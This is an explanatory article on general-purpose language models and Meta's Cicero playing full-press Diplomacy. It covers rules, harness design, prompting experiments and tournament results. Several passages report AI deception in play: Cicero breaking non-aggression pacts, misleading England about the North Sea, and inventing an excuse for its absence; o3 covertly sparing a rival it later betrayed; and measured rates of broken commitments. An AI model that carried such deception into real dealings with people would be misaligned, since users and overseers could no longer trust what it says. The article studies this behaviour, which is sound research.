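# General-purpose language models playing full-press Diplomacy, 2023 to 2025

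## What is full-press Diplomacy, and how did Cicero play it?

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one country. Between moves, the players bargain, form alliances and make promises that the rules don't enforce. They write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the full form of the game, called full press, players may send private or public messages before each set of moves, while the no-press version doesn't allow messages.

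Computer scientists have used the game as a test for decades because a good player has to both calculate and talk. From 2023 to 2025, researchers and hobbyists tried a new experiment, letting general-purpose chat models play full press against one another without training them for Diplomacy. When such a model promises peace and then attacks, it may have worked out a plan, or it may be imitating what people have written about a game famous for treachery. It is hard to tell which without knowing how much a promise matters in the game. Comparing the models with another program also helps, and the usual choice is Cicero, which Meta published in 2022. Cicero played at human level, but it used components that a chat model lacks.

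### The rules

The seven countries, or powers, are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Of the 75 regions on the map, 34 are supply centres, and each centre that a power holds supports one army or fleet. Under the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which starts with four of each. The other 12 centres have no owner at the start, and the powers usually compete for those first. A power that holds 18 centres at the end of a year wins outright, but this is uncommon. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) points out that most games end in an agreed draw or at a fixed date, and tournaments then use a formula to divide the points.

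A year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. In each, players first negotiate, and may say anything to anyone, then submit secret orders. A unit that has lost its province retreats or leaves the board. After the Fall turn, players build or remove units to match the number of centres they hold. Players may not negotiate during retreats and builds.

There are four kinds of order. A unit can hold its position or move to a neighbouring province, with armies restricted to land and fleets to seas and coasts. It can also support another unit, adding one to the strength of that unit's move or hold, if it could itself have moved into the province in question. A fleet at sea can convoy an army from one coast to another. Every unit has a strength of one, and a province can hold only one unit. If two forces contest a province, the stronger takes it and drives out any unit there, but if they are equal, neither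 can move in.

### An attack on Trieste

Suppose Italy opens in Spring 1901 by moving its Venice army north to Tyrolia and its Rome army up to Venice. Hobbyists call this the Tyrolia Attack. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The Game of Diplomacy* reports that it was the most popular Italian opening in British postal play, used in 23 per cent of games. Two Italian armies are now next to Trieste, an Austrian centre with one fleet in it. Italy writes to Austria that it wants peace. It can plausibly explain the army in Tyrolia, because The Diplomatic Pouch's *Shortcuts* notes that this army can just as well attack Munich, a German centre.

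In the Fall, Italy orders its army in Venice to move to Trieste and its army in Tyrolia to support the move. The outcome depends on the Austrian army in Vienna.

| Austria's Fall orders | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet holds Trieste; Vienna army goes elsewhere | 2 | 1 | Italy takes Trieste |
| Fleet holds Trieste; Vienna army supports it | 2 | 2 | Nobody moves |
| Fleet holds Trieste; Vienna army attacks Tyrolia | 1 | 1 | Nobody moves |

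The defence in the last row works because an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, even if the attack gains no ground. The exception is an attack from the province that the support is aimed at, so the fleet in Trieste could not have saved itself this way. Austria therefore had two good defences and needed only to suspect an attack to use one. Italy's message only had to keep one Austrian army busy elsewhere for one turn, for example facing the Russians in Galicia.

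A unit without support cannot push out another unit that stays in place, and a power with three units and neighbours on several sides cannot attack on one border while it guards the rest. It needs help, or at least a border where no one will attack. Support from a foreign unit counts as much as support from one's own, so much of the talk in a game is about who will support whom, and where.

Italy risked nothing by making its promise, since Austria could not check it until both sets of orders were revealed. But the timing of the attack mattered, because centres change hands only after a Fall turn. If Italy had attacked in the Spring, Austria would have had another round of negotiation and orders to win Trieste back before the capture counted. In the Fall the capture counts immediately, so Italy earns a fourth unit and Austria is left with two home centres, the only places it can build. But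 every player has now seen what Italy did. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* warn that a player who lies consistently will eventually have no willing allies, and Italy, with four centres, still needs 14 more to win.

### What it took before chat models

For most of the game's history as a research problem, programmers wrote the strategy by hand, and their programs negotiated in a fixed code of proposals and acceptances. These programs played far worse than humans. Neural networks first improved play in no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot send messages. In 2019 Paquette and colleagues trained a network called DipNet to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it beat the hand-written programs by a wide margin. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a 2022 DeepMind study, describes how later groups improved on DipNet with reinforcement learning,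 in which a program learns from the results of its own play. Most of this work was no-press. The DeepMind agents negotiated, but through a protocol for proposing contracts and not in ordinary language.

Diplomacy was particularly hard for reinforcement learning. A program can master chess or Go by playing copies of itself, because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that copies cannot beat is safe against any opponent. Diplomacy has seven players who need one another, so copies can settle into habits that no human ally would understand. Meta's researchers had seen this with a self-taught agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played poorly with several people. Adding language made the problem harder, because programs that talk only to each other tend to drift into gibberish. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, began the project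 in 2019 and expected it to take a decade, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

### How Cicero worked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Science*, December 2022), describes Cicero, an agent that took three years to build. One program wrote messages, another decided on moves, and a set of filters screened the messages before they reached other players.

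Cicero's messages were written by a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The team took a model trained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the site webDiplomacy.net. With only that training, it would have produced messages typical of Diplomacy players. So the team made it write each message to fit an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and the recipient. For example, if the intent had England supporting France into Burgundy, the model playing France would ask England for that support.

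To learn this, the model needed old messages with intents attached, and the human records contained none. The orders people gave were a poor substitute, since people lie and change their minds. The team trained a second model to predict orders from conversation, after removing the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest. They identified these by estimating how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. With this and a few other techniques, the attached orders matched the content of messages 97 per cent of the time on a small test set, against 77 per cent for a simpler method.

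The move chooser did most of the thinking. On each turn it began with a guess at what every player would do, based on how people had behaved in similar positions after similar conversations. Such guesses are gullible. Meta (2022) gave the example of an opponent who thanks the agent for agreeing to leave Paris. In the human records, messages like that follow real agreements, so a pure imitator might march out of Paris having agreed to nothing. Cicero corrected the guesses with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player wants to do well but does not stray too far from normal human play. Formally, each player picks a policy π, a set of probabilities over possible orders, to maximise

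U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the value the player can expect given what the others are likely to do, τ is the human-like guess, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from τ. As λ shrinks, the prediction moves from imitation towards self-interest. The algorithm repeatedly adjusted each player's policy in turn. The values came from self-play without dialogue, and the same method kept that play close to human habits. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used a reward model from this part of Cicero to flag proposals in Diplomacy that were probably deceptive.

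Cicero then chose its own orders as the best reply to these predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fitted the conversation. It gave this bonus less weight than it did when predicting other players' orders, so the conversation influenced its predictions more than its own choices.

The planned orders went back to the message writer as the intent. For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner chose whichever of the recipient's plausible orders was best for Cicero. It repeated all this whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and at the deadline Cicero played its latest plan. In one example Cicero, playing France, proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England accepted, Cicero expected an English retreat with a probability of 85 per cent and pulled its own fleet back as agreed. If England replied with hostility, Cicero expected an attack and stayed to fight. If England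 asked France to give up two positions as well, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies where they were.

Cicero used filters to remove messages that were still flawed. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected 53 per cent of the model's messages in tournament games. Another filter removed messages that conflicted with Cicero's plan. A further filter estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and removed those that would harm them, such as a message telling a neighbour which of its provinces Cicero was about to attack.

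### Forty games, and what won them

Between August and October 2022 the team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its 82 opponents did not know that a program was playing. The games stopped at the end of 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres. For example, a player with 10 centres would get 100/250, or 40 per cent, if the others held 8, 6, 5, 5, 0 and 0. An average player gets one seventh, about 14 per cent. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent and its opponents 12.4. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that an account might be a bot, but this had no consequences.

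Those results do not show which part of Cicero was responsible for them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated this, first by running 180 games in which Cicero filled all seven seats. Four copies were mute. Depending on the game, the other three sent Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The most effective kind of message added an estimated 0.2 centres compared with random messages (margin of error −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

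This is strong evidence that sending messages did little to help Cicero against copies of itself. It is weaker evidence about games with people, because one copy's suggestions changed another copy's plans only 7 per cent of the time, and no human in the study played against a Cicero that could not send messages.

Humans did play against the talking version of Cicero in 24 further games, with two to four humans in each game and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Its advantage varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for humans. The averages were 6.9 and 1.1 as Turkey, and 4.1 and 3.9 as Italy.

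Wongkamjan and colleagues also had the humans enter their planned orders before each round of talks, which let them count how often a suggestion changed someone's mind. Suggestions from one human to another succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's suggestions to humans. The humans in these games knew that a bot was playing and became good at spotting it, so distrust of machines may explain some of the gap. Still, together with the self-play result, the gap suggests that Cicero won because of its moves rather than its messages. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee asked Jonathan May, one of the researchers, about Cicero's messages. May replied, "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before."

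### Was Cicero honest?

Meta presented honesty as one reason for Cicero's success. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human level by making the agent "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it did not lie, and that achieving this meant overcoming all the human lying in the language model's training data. He added that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quoted Mike Lewis, another member of the team, as saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", though he allowed that it sometimes changed its mind.

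Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023) after going through the game records. In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would come to England's defence if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero reported this to Germany. In another game Cicero, as Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and told the Russian player it had expected Russia to attack first. Another time, the system went down for ten minutes and Cicero, asked where it had been, replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

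The Russian case fits Lewis's description of a changed mind. Cicero kept recalculating its orders until the deadline, and an earlier agreement affected them only through the small bonus for fitting the conversation. It also did not model how its conduct would affect a relationship later in the game. The remark about a girlfriend had nothing to do with strategy, and the simplest reading is that the message writer was imitating what people type when they have been away.

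The North Sea case is harder for Meta, because the deal with Germany came first. Still, Cicero's design suggests how it could have happened without a decision to deceive. Cicero's messages followed its real plan only for the current turn. The intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, and an offer to defend England against a future invader is at least partly about later turns. The filter that dropped harmful messages would also tend to block a warning to England and let a reassurance through. This explanation is inferred from the published design, and nobody has traced that particular message. It would not persuade Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some end other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. By that definition, a filter that favours reassuring messages contributes to deception.

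Park and colleagues collected cases without measuring how common they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with software that compared the moves players stated in messages with the orders they then gave. It found a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2 per cent of human messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of messages between humans. These figures are rough, because about half of the software's alarms were false and it could not detect a betrayed alliance unless someone had named a specific move. Human players nevertheless marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. On this evidence, "largely honest" is a fair description of Cicero compared with human players. The claim that it would "never intentionally backstab" holds only if none of its broken commitments was intentional.

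### Planning engines and off-the-shelf models

Cicero is hard to judge partly because its messages and its orders came from different programs. A language model wrote the messages, and a planning engine chose all the orders. A planning engine is a separate program that searches over or predicts all players' moves and chooses the orders for the player. Software that only describes the board to a model or lists the legal orders is not a planning engine, because the model still chooses the orders.

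An off-the-shelf model is a general chat model used as released, without further training on Diplomacy by the people running the game. It may still know a good deal about Diplomacy. Strategy articles and game reports are common on the web, so a model trained on web text was very likely trained on some of them. But it has not had anything like Cicero's training on 40,408 human games.

The two terms are independent. One can attach a planning engine to an off-the-shelf model, or train a model on Diplomacy and give it no engine. An off-the-shelf model without an engine must predict the moves of six rivals itself. It also writes both the promise to Austria and the order to its unit in Venice, so a mismatch between them cannot be explained by a lack of communication between two programs.

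## How does a chat model take a turn?

A chat model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a program, called a harness, to describe the position in words, deliver messages and turn the model's replies into moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness that lets any chat model play full press. An earlier version of the paper (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) includes the harness's prompts, which are the instructions the model receives.

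*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) sorts harnesses by how they handle a move. Some give the model a set of legal moves to choose from. Others let the model propose a move, check it, and ask again if it is illegal. In a third type, the code picks the move without the model. Even a simple check can change results. In a chess contest between chat models, illegal moves accounted for 78 per cent of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lou and colleagues then had Flash write its own move-checking program. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with that program won 56.3 per cent of the time against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2 per cent.

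The Diplomacy harness lists legal moves and checks the model's replies. It picks an order itself only when the model fails to supply a usable one.

### The board as text

The first version didn't work. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), Duffy recalls that the team converted the map into tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze partway through a move, and the models gave seemingly random orders, many of which broke the rules. Sam Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether a person could play from that description. Nobody could have, so the team rewrote it in plain text that set out who controlled what, which territories connected, and which moves mattered at that moment.

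In the current version, the model receives the position of every unit and the owner of every centre. It also receives its goals, its view of every other player, its recent private notes, past orders and their results, and the year the game will end. The harness then adds a short entry for each of the model's units. The entry that Duffy and colleagues print for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, contains the following information:

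| Part of the entry | What it lists for the fleet in Sevastopol |
|---|---|
| Neighbours | Armenia, the Black Sea, Rumania |
| Nearest foreign units | Turkish fleet in Ankara, Turkish armies in Constantinople and Smyrna, each with a path |
| Nearest centres Russia doesn't own | Ankara, Bulgaria, Constantinople, each with a path |
| Legal orders | Hold, or move to Armenia, Rumania or the Black Sea |
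| Units that could support each order | For example, the Turkish fleet in Ankara for a move to Armenia, or the Austrian army in Budapest for a move to Rumania |

The harness works out paths separately for armies and fleets. An army can go from Sevastopol to Smyrna through Armenia, which is next to both. A fleet has to go through the Black Sea and Constantinople, because Armenia and Smyrna share only an inland border. Chat models could easily get details like this wrong, so it helps that the software works them out.

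The prompt can also mislead a model. In the Sevastopol entry, the units appear to be in their starting positions, so Rumania would be an unowned supply centre one step away. The list of nearest centres omits it and names three that are further off. To spot the best target, a model would have to know the map or find Rumania elsewhere in the prompt. The paper's example for an Italian army in Venice makes the opposite error by listing Tyrolia as an unowned supply centre when it has no centre. Duffy and colleagues don't mention either error, and the second may be only a mistake in the printed figure.

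### From messages to orders

Before any of this, each model receives a standing instruction that states which country it is playing and gives its goal as "Achieve world domination by controlling 18 supply centers". The tips that follow include "Expand aggressively", a reminder to give every unit an order, and advice to avoid passive holds.

The target of 18 centres comes from the rules, but Duffy and colleagues added the rest of the advice themselves. They write that they used simple baseline prompts with minimal instruction for their benchmark, to avoid biasing the models' behaviour. In the baseline prompts they print, however, they instruct every player to attack, so any explanation of why a model turned on a neighbour has to take that instruction into account.

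In the benchmark games, the models then negotiate for three rounds before each set of moves. All seven write at the same time, so a model can't answer a proposal until the next round. Each can message any of the others privately or everyone at once. Three rounds leave time for an offer, a reply and a confirmation, but no model can reply to messages sent in the last round. Human players can usually go back and forth until the deadline. Each model is prompted to send at least one message and preferably several, giving priority to messages that await an answer.

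Other organisers have set different limits. The public tournament that Duffy's project streamed in June 2025 allowed each model up to five messages per negotiation phase, according to its rules page, Every's *AI Diplomacy*. *Cogplomacy*, Softmax's league for language models on the same map, also has all seven players write simultaneously before each movement phase.

After a round of messages, the harness prompts the model to summarise what the players agreed, update its goals, and place each rival on a five-step scale: Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally. The harness records these ratings as numbers from −2 to 2. The model also writes down its plan for the turn, including any moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them".

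The model needs the summary because each request to it contains no record of earlier events unless the harness includes one. The prompt for the summary includes a warning that the full record of the negotiations won't be available when the model chooses its orders, so the summary must include anything important. The diary serves the same purpose over the whole game. It is a set of private notes that the harness stores and shows to the model on later turns. Duffy explains that the team added the diary and the five-step scale after asking what people keep in mind while they play.

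This arrangement affects how much researchers can learn from a broken promise. If a model leaves an agreement out of its summary, it may later break it without having decided to. If it records the agreement, researchers have a statement of its intentions from before it wrote its orders, which is more than they usually have for a human player. But asking a model whether it intends to keep its word isn't neutral, because each time the harness asks, the question also brings up the option of breaking it.

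The model then writes its orders. The prompt for this step opens with "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." The model reasons in writing before listing its orders in standard notation. For Italy's attack on Trieste, described earlier, it would have to write "A VEN - TRI" for the army in Venice and "A TYR S A VEN - TRI" for the supporting army in Tyrolia. If it ordered both armies to move to Trieste instead, each would have a strength of one, and neither would get in. To prevent this mistake, the prompt includes a rule that one unit moves to the target and any others support it. Another rule requires orders for fleets moving to Spain, Bulgaria or St Petersburg to specify the coast.

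The list of possible orders covers the moves that the model's own units can make and the support they can give one another. According to the prompt, it does not cover support for another power's units, which the model has to work out from the map. A model playing Russia can see from the list that the Turkish fleet in Ankara could help it into Armenia, but it must work out any order that helps Turkey in return. Orders that help an ally are the hardest to get right, and a model may promise help and then fail to give it by mistake because the order it writes is invalid.

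Finally, the harness checks the reply. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds, answers in the wrong format or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails too, it orders the unit to hold or, during negotiation, sends no message. Holding is also the game's default for a unit without orders, according to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), the paper on DipNet. In the game record, though, these substitutes look the same as the model's own choices. If a unit holds after its player promised to attack, the player may have chosen that out of caution or treachery, or the harness may not have received a valid reply.

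### Where the orders go wrong

The game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the benchmark models' orders. At those rates, a power with ten units loses about one order per turn. Duffy and colleagues call the rates quite high but expected them, because nobody had trained these models for Diplomacy.

It is surprising that models make so many errors when given a list of legal moves, because in chess such a list can nearly eliminate them. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess test for language models, found that Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves 0.3 per cent of the time with the list and 8.7 per cent without it. For Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model adapted to chess, the rates were 0.2 and 30.7 per cent. A Diplomacy player may write a dozen orders per turn, some of which name two units and two provinces, while a chess player makes only one move. The Diplomacy list also leaves out orders to support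 other powers. Either difference could explain the higher error rate, but Duffy and colleagues did not separate their effects.

An order can also be legal and achieve nothing. According to Duffy and colleagues, about half of the orders to support another unit's move succeeded, although this varied by model. Some failed because an opponent attacked the supporting unit or drove it out, which may reflect good play by the opponent rather than a mistake by the model. Others were legal but had no effect, which can happen when the other unit doesn't make the supported move. In those cases the model failed to coordinate with another player or to match its own units' orders.

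The most common weakness was passivity. Many models, particularly the smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time and seldom used support or convoys, a way of playing that gains few centres. Only large models such as Grok 4, o3 and DeepSeek's model used support and convoys regularly.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models may hold so often because they saw too little writing on Diplomacy strategy in training. Since such writing is common on the web, a simpler explanation is that a hold is always legal and needs no other unit to cooperate, so a model that struggles with the notation or the map can fall back on it. Elsewhere in the paper, the team likewise describes holds as a safe but inferior choice for weaker models.

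Most models also made more invalid orders per turn as they acquired more units. Some increase is expected even at a constant error rate, because a player with more units gives more orders. But the share of orders that succeeded also fell as the prompt grew longer, and the prompt grows with every new unit. For OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, the number of errors hardly rose. Gaining units makes the game harder to describe and to play, so a weak model may run into trouble as it gets ahead.

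### Replaying one phase

The team needed many trials to find out which prompt changes would help. Full games are poorly suited to this because they are expensive and vary a great deal even with the same players, since one lucky capture in 1902 can decide what happens for the next 20 game years.

The team's solution is called critical state analysis. The researchers save a game at one phase, change something, such as a paragraph of the prompt, and replay that phase from the same position 30 to 120 times. They then compare the results with those from the unchanged version. The replays use about one eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games to 1930 would need. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for a model's work. Duffy and colleagues put the price of an experiment with 120 replays at under $10.

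The number of replays limits what an experiment can detect. If something happens in half of the replays, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 replays and about 9 with 120. The position matters too, since advice that helps in a crowded endgame might do nothing in the opening. A replay also stops after one phase, so it can't show whether a change led to a win. It can only show immediate effects, such as a model writing more valid orders or, as in the team's experiment on persuasion, a rival changing its label from Enemy to something friendlier.

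The team used this method to test three changes to the order prompt, with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers. They chose this open 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral because it made many errors and so had room to improve.

The team first added a short summary listing only the possible moves, which were already in the detailed entries for each unit. More of the model's orders then succeeded, even though the summary gave it no new information. This suggests that some of its errors came from difficulty finding the right line in a long prompt.

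In another test, the team added an explanation of support and 12 worked examples. Orders improved overall, but most of the gain was in ordinary moves, and support orders hardly improved. The examples may have helped the model with notation in general, or with the rule that only one unit should move to each target, without teaching it to coordinate.

The remaining change removed the record of past orders. The team had noticed that orders from earlier rounds tended to influence the models, and success rates clearly rose without the record. If a model has held for five turns, the record is full of its own holds, and it may continue the pattern, as language models often do with repeated text. However, removing the record has a drawback that this test couldn't measure. Past orders show who attacked whom and who kept an agreement, and without them the model has to rely on its diary and its labels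 for the other players.

All three changes together worked best.

### Telling the model to attack

The team also rewrote the prompt in three stages to discourage holding. It tracked the results with Mistral-Small, another open model with 24 billion parameters.

| Prompt | What the team added | Share of holds in Mistral-Small's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | An order of priorities: support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
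| Version 2 | Encouragement to take risks, with the argument that even failed moves tie down defenders | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Much stronger language, targets to fill in, and more examples of support | 24.1% |

Version 3 of the prompt included the statement "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". It also had a line for the model to fill in with the number of centres it would capture that turn, which had to be greater than zero.

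With version 3, moves made up 66.1 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders, and support and convoys together made up roughly 10 per cent, so the model had become much more active but still attacked mostly with single units. The success rate of moves also rose with each version in all the models tested, and Mistral-Small's success rate for support went up by 18 per cent.

Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with version 3, where it also captured almost twice as many centres. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but if the prompts were equally good, a gap this wide would appear only about once in 50 such comparisons.

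The cause of the improvement is less clear, because version 3 combined aggressive language, a form that made the model choose a target, and extra examples, and Duffy and colleagues did not run full games with each of these separately. The wording about holds is also false for Diplomacy. Austria could have saved Trieste by holding with support, and a player who sends every unit forward leaves its own centres open. Constant attack may work well against models that spend half their turns standing still, but much less well against opponents who counterattack.

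The same prompts didn't help every model equally. Duffy's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, an article in Every, reports that aggressive prompts turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from an easily beaten player into a strong one, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong with the basic prompts. A ranking based on a single prompt may therefore partly reflect how well that prompt suits each model.

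### Does the harness plan for the model?

The harness describes the map in text, measures distances, lists legal orders, stores the notes and enforces the rules. The model decides whom to trust, what to say, which centres to go for and how to combine its units, and it predicts what its rivals will do. This division is least clear for the list of legal orders and the paths to nearby centres, because they save the model some work that a human player would do by looking at the board.

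Knowing the legal orders solves only a small part of the problem, because they can be combined in so many ways. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) estimates that each unit has about 10 legal orders on the first turn. A power with three units can therefore choose among roughly 1,000 combinations, and the 22 units on the board have about 10^22 between them. In the largest phase of the human games in that study's dataset, the total for all players was about 10^64. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) puts the upper end for one player at 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each. A complete list of those orders would have about 440 lines, but they could be combined in about 10^24 ways. The list would not show which combinations are good, and a support order often does nothing unless other orders match it exactly.

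Evidence from chess points the same way, at least for stronger models. In the ChessArena results, Doubao found a top move 51.4 per cent of the time with or without a list of legal moves, so the list prevented illegal moves without improving its choices. The smaller Qwen model did choose better with the list, finding a top move 44.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.8 per cent without it. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play against an opponent that moved at random, and scored them so that 50 meant as many wins as losses. Without the option to look up legal moves, Grok 3 Mini dropped from 61.7 to 36.7, while o4-mini still scored 86.7. A weak model may be unable to play without such a list, while a strong one gains much less from it.

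The paths help slightly more, because the harness selects what to bring to the model's attention. An entry that names the nearest enemy and the nearest unowned centre nudges the model towards a short-range attack. But the harness selects by distance alone, and doesn't account for whether the centre is defended, whether its owner is an ally, or how a third player would respond. It also never predicts a rival's move or compares plans, both of which Cicero's planning engine did on every turn.

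The rewritten prompts give the model more strategic help than either the list or the paths. "Expand aggressively" is a strategy, and version 3 supplies a detailed one, with priorities, targets and a rule against standing still. People developed this advice by watching the models fail. It stays the same whatever the position, so it can't replace a planning engine, which responds to the board. But when Devstral-Small wins nine games out of ten with it, the wins are partly due to human strategic advice.

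## How well do chat models play against one another?

Some of the earliest full-press games between off-the-shelf models used rules that reward peace. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) used them to measure how well language models cooperate, which ordinary Diplomacy tests poorly because one player's success comes at the expense of the others. In 2025 Duffy's project used the ordinary rules, first in a public tournament and then in a benchmark where every model faced the same opponents.

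### Points for disarming

In Welfare Diplomacy, a power earns points each winter equal to the number of centres it holds minus the number of units it has. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A power with five centres and two units earns three points that year. Disbanding both units would raise that to five, but would leave its centres undefended against any neighbour with an army.

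Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable on a simplified map, where each player starts with one centre and has one unowned centre next to it. The players agree to take their unowned centres in the first year and to disband all their units at the end of a set year. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others take that player's centres. With six or more players, nobody can gain by cheating alone unless exactly two years remain after the set year, which gives a cheat time to seize undefended centres but doesn't give the others time to retaliate. Everyone earns more if they all disarm early, but this is only safe if the players can work together to punish a cheat.

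The team then had six models play on the normal map: GPT-4, the base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. In each game one model ran all seven powers for ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most games used more than three million tokens, so the team ran only five per model.

They scored each game with a geometric mean, which is high only if every power does reasonably well:

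W = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

Here u₁ to u₇ are the seven powers' average points per year. If six powers earn 4 points a year and the seventh earns 1, W is about 3.3. If the seventh earns nothing, W is zero. The highest possible W is about 4.8, which the powers reach by peacefully dividing all 34 centres in the first year, with five each for six powers and four for the other, and then disbanding all their units.

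GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 did better than a program that chose its orders at random, while many of the others matched that program or did worse. Mukobi and colleagues write in their introduction that most of their agents achieved high welfare, but their results support this only for the two strongest models. The weaker models could mostly follow the format and write valid orders, so they had more trouble with strategy than with mechanics. Llama 2, for instance, captured no additional centres and alternated between building and disbanding units.

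GPT-4's games were very calm. Its powers took unowned centres, soon began disbanding units and did not rearm. They rarely argued about who should get what. In one opening, Austria announced that it would move towards Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it had planned the same, and Austria gave way at once. Welfare fell considerably without messages and tended to rise with more rounds of them.

The calm depended on nobody attacking. To test this, the team built an exploiter that switched between GPT-4 and a network DeepMind had trained for no-press Diplomacy. GPT-4 played until the other powers had ten or fewer units, or for three years at most. The network then took over and began conquering the neighbours. Once the exploiter held more than ten centres, or when two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points.

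A single exploiter gained at the other players' expense. The models failed to defend against obvious attacks, kept disarming next to an aggressor, and did not organise a joint response. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous" because they continued to attribute peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had started attacking. The size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain. The team ran one game for each of five starting countries and reported the largest gain, which could reflect a single lucky game.

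The exploiter needed the trained network for its attacks. The team had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well. So the chat models of 2023 were poor at both defending themselves and exploiting players with weak defenses.

The team also had GPT-4 play by the ordinary rules, and it became more aggressive. It moved into occupied provinces and proposed attacks on third parties, although it always described its attacks as defensive. Its powers took centres from one another much more often than under the welfare rules. But the few games the researchers examined closely had far less conflict than typical games between people. A peaceful player can do very well under the welfare rules but falls behind players who expand under the ordinary ones.

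### Eighteen models on a live stream

By the June 2025 tournament, many more models were available. Every lists 18 contestants: four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two each from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one each from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Nous Research. Seven played at a time, and viewers could watch on Twitch.

Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, which it calls "ChatGPT 3.0", won overwhelmingly over 15 games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won once, and DeepSeek's R1 came close to winning more than once. Firstpost doesn't say how many games o3 won. The total number of games is also unclear, because Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a newsletter from the same month, mentions dozens of games of up to 36 hours each. Perhaps the organisers counted only some as tournament runs.

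Fifteen games are enough to identify one dominant player but not to rank the rest. They have 105 seats in total, so each of the 18 models would have played about six games if the seats were shared evenly. If all the models were equally good, each would have won 0.8 games on average. Gemini's win and R1's near misses are therefore about what luck would produce. A large majority of wins for o3 is more than luck would produce, because an average player would average only about two wins even if it played in all 15 games.

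The country a model plays is another source of luck. A model with six games can't have played all seven countries, and in the Cicero self-play games described earlier, playing France instead of Russia was worth almost three centres. A model's results also depended on its opponents. In one of o3's wins, according to Every, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany, and o3 led a coalition against it but secretly kept it from elimination, then took the victory itself at the last moment. Against different opponents, the same strategy might have let another player win.

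The organisers weren't training the models, so the models didn't learn anything from one game to the next, although Every's summary of the tournament said the best ones "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". The tournament also can't show that lying caused the wins, because the strongest player lied but may have won for other reasons.

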